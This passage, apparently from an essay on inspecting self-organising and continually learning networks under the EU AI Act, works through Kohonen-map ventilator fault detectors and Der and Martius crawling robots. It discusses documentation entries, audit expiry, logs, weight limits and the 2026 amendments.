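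Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand at every level. They removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip while it ran video games. Some removals stopped only one of the games. Each of those transistors does a simple job that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them "the transistors for" that game. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip organises its processing.

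*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates the same problem. In it, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how it produces a picture.

An explanation of a part should let an inspector predict behaviour in a new situation. The eigenvalue analysis of Der and Martius's controllers can do this without a stated objective.

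### What remains of the recipe without a loss

When a network has no stated loss, an inspector can still ask for its learning rule, architecture and training data. These can be enough to predict the final weights under Oja's rule or, with the starting weights and training schedules, to replay the training of a Kohonen map. Lillicrap and Kording propose studying brains mainly through anatomy and plasticity rules, which together might explain how experience shapes what a brain computes.

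Without a known objective, the inspector does lose something. An inspector can sometimes use an objective to predict where training will end without following each step, as with R for Oja's rule. An objective also provides a standard for judging failure. Kohonen's rule doesn't define a folded map as worse than an ordered one, so people have to make that judgement themselves.

If the network runs in a closed loop with its surroundings, the inspector also needs those surroundings or a good simulation of them. Details that seem minor, such as the noise levels in PaN networks, can matter too.

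A recipe describes every network it could produce. Scientists usually want to know about that whole range, but an auditor often has to judge one network with its own history. PaN networks with the same recipe developed different preferences, so the auditor has to examine the network itself too. The recipe is still the better place to start, because it is short and helps the auditor choose what to measure.

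### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", according to the definition of an AI system on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the same phrase in its definition. Its members approved that wording in November 2023, dropping an earlier requirement that humans define the objectives. A memorandum from the OECD (2024) clarifies the definition and aims to keep it relevant and technically sound.

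The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that someone can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

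This meaning of "implicit objective" covers much more than a quantity that learning steadily improves. It would include R, but it might also include "staying away from walls", if an observer deduced that goal from watching a robot. Because the meaning is so broad, a company cannot escape the law just by leaving out a loss function. But the term is also a weak guide for inspection, since an observer can deduce some goal from almost any behaviour.

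The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with certain tasks.

Self-organising networks can fall under the definition. The guidelines list clustering and anomaly detection among unsupervised learning techniques, and they count biological systems as machine-based if they provide computational capacity. They exclude software intended solely for visualisation, so a Kohonen map that only displays data might be exempt, but one that raises alarms probably would not be.

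The EU AI Act imposes no duties on the providers of most AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation with the contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) has an almost identical entry for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Both entries are required only "as applicable", so the provider of a network without a stated objective might argue that there is nothing to enter.

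The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for general-purpose models comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Part of the law | Date of application |
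|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Corresponding rules for AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

### Filling in the entry for a fault detector

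A company might sell a Kohonen map that monitors the motor of a hospital ventilator. The map is trained on recordings of healthy motors and raises an alarm if a new reading is too far from every prototype. Its purpose is to protect patients, so it is a safety component. If the ventilator also needs a third-party assessment as a medical device, the map is high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, a map used only to improve performance or quality control would not be a safety component unless its failure endangered health and safety.

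The company could truthfully write that the map isn't designed to optimise anything, since Kohonen's rule has no single energy function in general. It could also give the objective as low quantisation error, if it used that error to choose the settings, or as fault detection, which is why it built the product. None of these answers would let an inspector predict when the alarm will sound.

For that, the inspector needs to know how the company chose the alarm distance. Suppose it tried two distances on recordings of 1,000 healthy motors and 20 faulty ones. The last two columns give the total cost, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed fault as either 20 or 5:

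| Alarm distance | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 20 | Cost if a miss counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 | 125 | 35 |

A company that assigns a penalty of 20 to a miss would choose a distance of 1, while one that assigns a penalty of 5 would choose 2. Their products would contain identical maps but catch different numbers of faults. The penalty is an explicit objective, but the company applied it to the alarm rather than to the map's learning. Someone who read "designed to optimise for" as a question about the learning rule would leave the penalty out. Other parts of Annex IV might reveal it, because they cover the main design choices, the accuracy measures and why those measures are appropriate.

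### Filling in the entry for a robot

Annex IV would no longer apply directly to a robot that crawls through tunnels using Der and Martius's plasticity rule. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to separate product laws. But the Commission must add rules to the EU's machinery law that reflect the relevant requirements for high-risk systems, so the robot's maker may still have to answer a similar question.

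A literal answer would be "nothing", followed by the update rule. The maker could instead name the squared error from which Der and Martius derived the rule, but a motionless robot would have zero error. If the maker tried 40 combinations of gain and time constant and kept the one that crawled farthest, then distance was an objective during development. A more useful entry would therefore be:

*The update rule contains no performance target. We chose the gain and time constant from 40 combinations by the distance crawled on dry concrete. We have not tested other surfaces.*

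Even this leaves out the contribution of the robot's body, which Annex IV covers only partly, through its entries on hardware. Annex IV requires a description of the development steps but doesn't expressly mention rejected versions, so an inspector should ask for the results of all 40 combinations. If the robot hardly moved with 39 of them, a small change in the robot or its surroundings might stop it crawling.

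The entry on training data also fits this robot badly. It covers how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data sets, but the robot produces its own data by moving, so a description of the data's origin would have to describe the tunnels where the robot works.

Even a complete and honest entry would describe only the design, and the robot may learn to do something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

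### When an audit expires

An audit of a network with fixed weights can remain valid as long as the network's surroundings stay similar. If the network keeps learning in use, its weights start to change from the audited ones with the next input.

How fast the audited weights disappear depends on the learning rule. In a Kohonen map, if a unit moves 1% of the way towards each input it wins, half of its audited weight is gone after 69 wins and about 95% after 300. A unit that never wins and has no winning neighbours doesn't change. In Der and Martius's controllers, old correlations fade with a time constant of at most four seconds in the experiments they describe. If the robot keeps moving about as much as before, correlations from the time of the audit contribute less than 0.01% of the weights 40 seconds later.

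How much the weights change is a poor guide to whether the audit still holds. All of a crawling robot's weights can change while it goes on crawling, because the movement keeps producing similar weights. In the ventilator map, slow changes in the prototypes can make the alarm useless. Suppose a worn bearing raises one measured value by 0.002 with each reading, and the alarm distance is 1. A frozen map sounds the alarm after about 500 readings. In a learning map whose prototype moves 1% of the way towards each reading, the prototype never trails by more than 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, which is too little to trigger the alarm. After 5,000 readings, the motor is ten alarm distances from its healthy state, and the learning map has still not raised an alarm.

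The network has learned to treat a failing motor as normal while following its rule correctly, so comparing the rule with its description would not reveal the problem. An audit should therefore expire when the network fails a fixed set of tests, and the operator should repeat those tests after a set number of updates rather than once a year. For the ventilator, the tests should include recordings of motors that wear out slowly.

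### Logs, frozen copies and limits on change

A log of inputs can be more useful than a log of weights, and it takes less space. A robot with 18 joint sensors, read 50 times a second at two bytes per reading, produces about 156 megabytes a day. Saving its 324 four-byte weights at the same rate would take 5.6 gigabytes a day. With the rule, the starting weights and the inputs, an inspector can recalculate every later weight. But small rounding differences can grow during a long replay, especially if the controller is chaotic, so the robot should also save its weights once a minute. That adds less than two megabytes a day.

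The maker of the ventilator map can keep a frozen copy from the audit and run it alongside the learning map. Both receive the same readings, so a difference between their outputs is a warning. This works much worse for the robot, because the copy needs its own body or a simulator as soon as its commands differ from the live robot's. Permanently freezing the live controller would prevent further change, but it could also remove the behaviour, as it did in one of Dittrich and colleagues' evolved walkers.

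An inspector can also ask for limits on how much the network changes. If every prototype in the ventilator map must stay within 0.5 of its audited value, the alarm sounds after about 750 readings instead of never. The map can still adjust to small, harmless changes, such as a warmer room.

A limit on the weights gives less protection in the robot, because Der and Martius's rule already holds their overall size constant, and robots with this kind of controller have still crawled, swayed and turned a wheel. A cap on the robot's speed or motor force, enforced outside the network, works regardless of what the network has learned, and an inspector can test it without knowing any objective.

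### Systems that learn after sale

The AI Act allows for systems that learn while in use. The European Commission explains that an adaptive system may give different results for the same input as it changes, and that a system doesn't have to be adaptive to count as AI. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This matters for a network that learns from its own past decisions about people, but in a crawling robot the effect of outputs on later inputs makes learning possible.

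Under Article 43, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission, this is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. The documentation must describe these changes and the system's resulting performance.

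The company with the ventilator map could meet this requirement by stating that prototypes may move by up to 0.5 and that this could delay an alarm from about 500 readings to about 750. The robot's maker would find it harder, because it can specify the update rule in advance but the robot's performance depends on where the robot goes. The more reasonable reading is that the maker must also set limits on the robot's behaviour and test them in a range of tunnels, since otherwise every behaviour that the rule could produce would count as planned.

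Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to help identify substantial modifications, and Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. But the logs need not contain every input or weight, so a list of alarms and restarts might satisfy the law without allowing anyone to replay the learning.

The 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, including a template, by 2 September 2027. They also create a separate category for "AI systems that learn from their environment" in the list that organisations use when they apply for authority to assess high-risk systems. The European Union has therefore recognised that assessing these systems takes particular expertise, but the category doesn't specify which tests to run.

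The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office demand access to some systems and explanations of them, and order operators to keep data. These powers cover certain systems built on general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms or search engines. They wouldn't cover the ventilator map or the robot, so national authorities would have to use their own powers.

Products already on sale get a further exemption. If the company first sells its ventilator map before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties generally apply only if the map's design changes significantly after that date. The amendments don't specify whether years of learning under an unchanged rule count as a design change. If such learning doesn't count, a map could learn to ignore a failing motor without the documentation rules ever applying to it.
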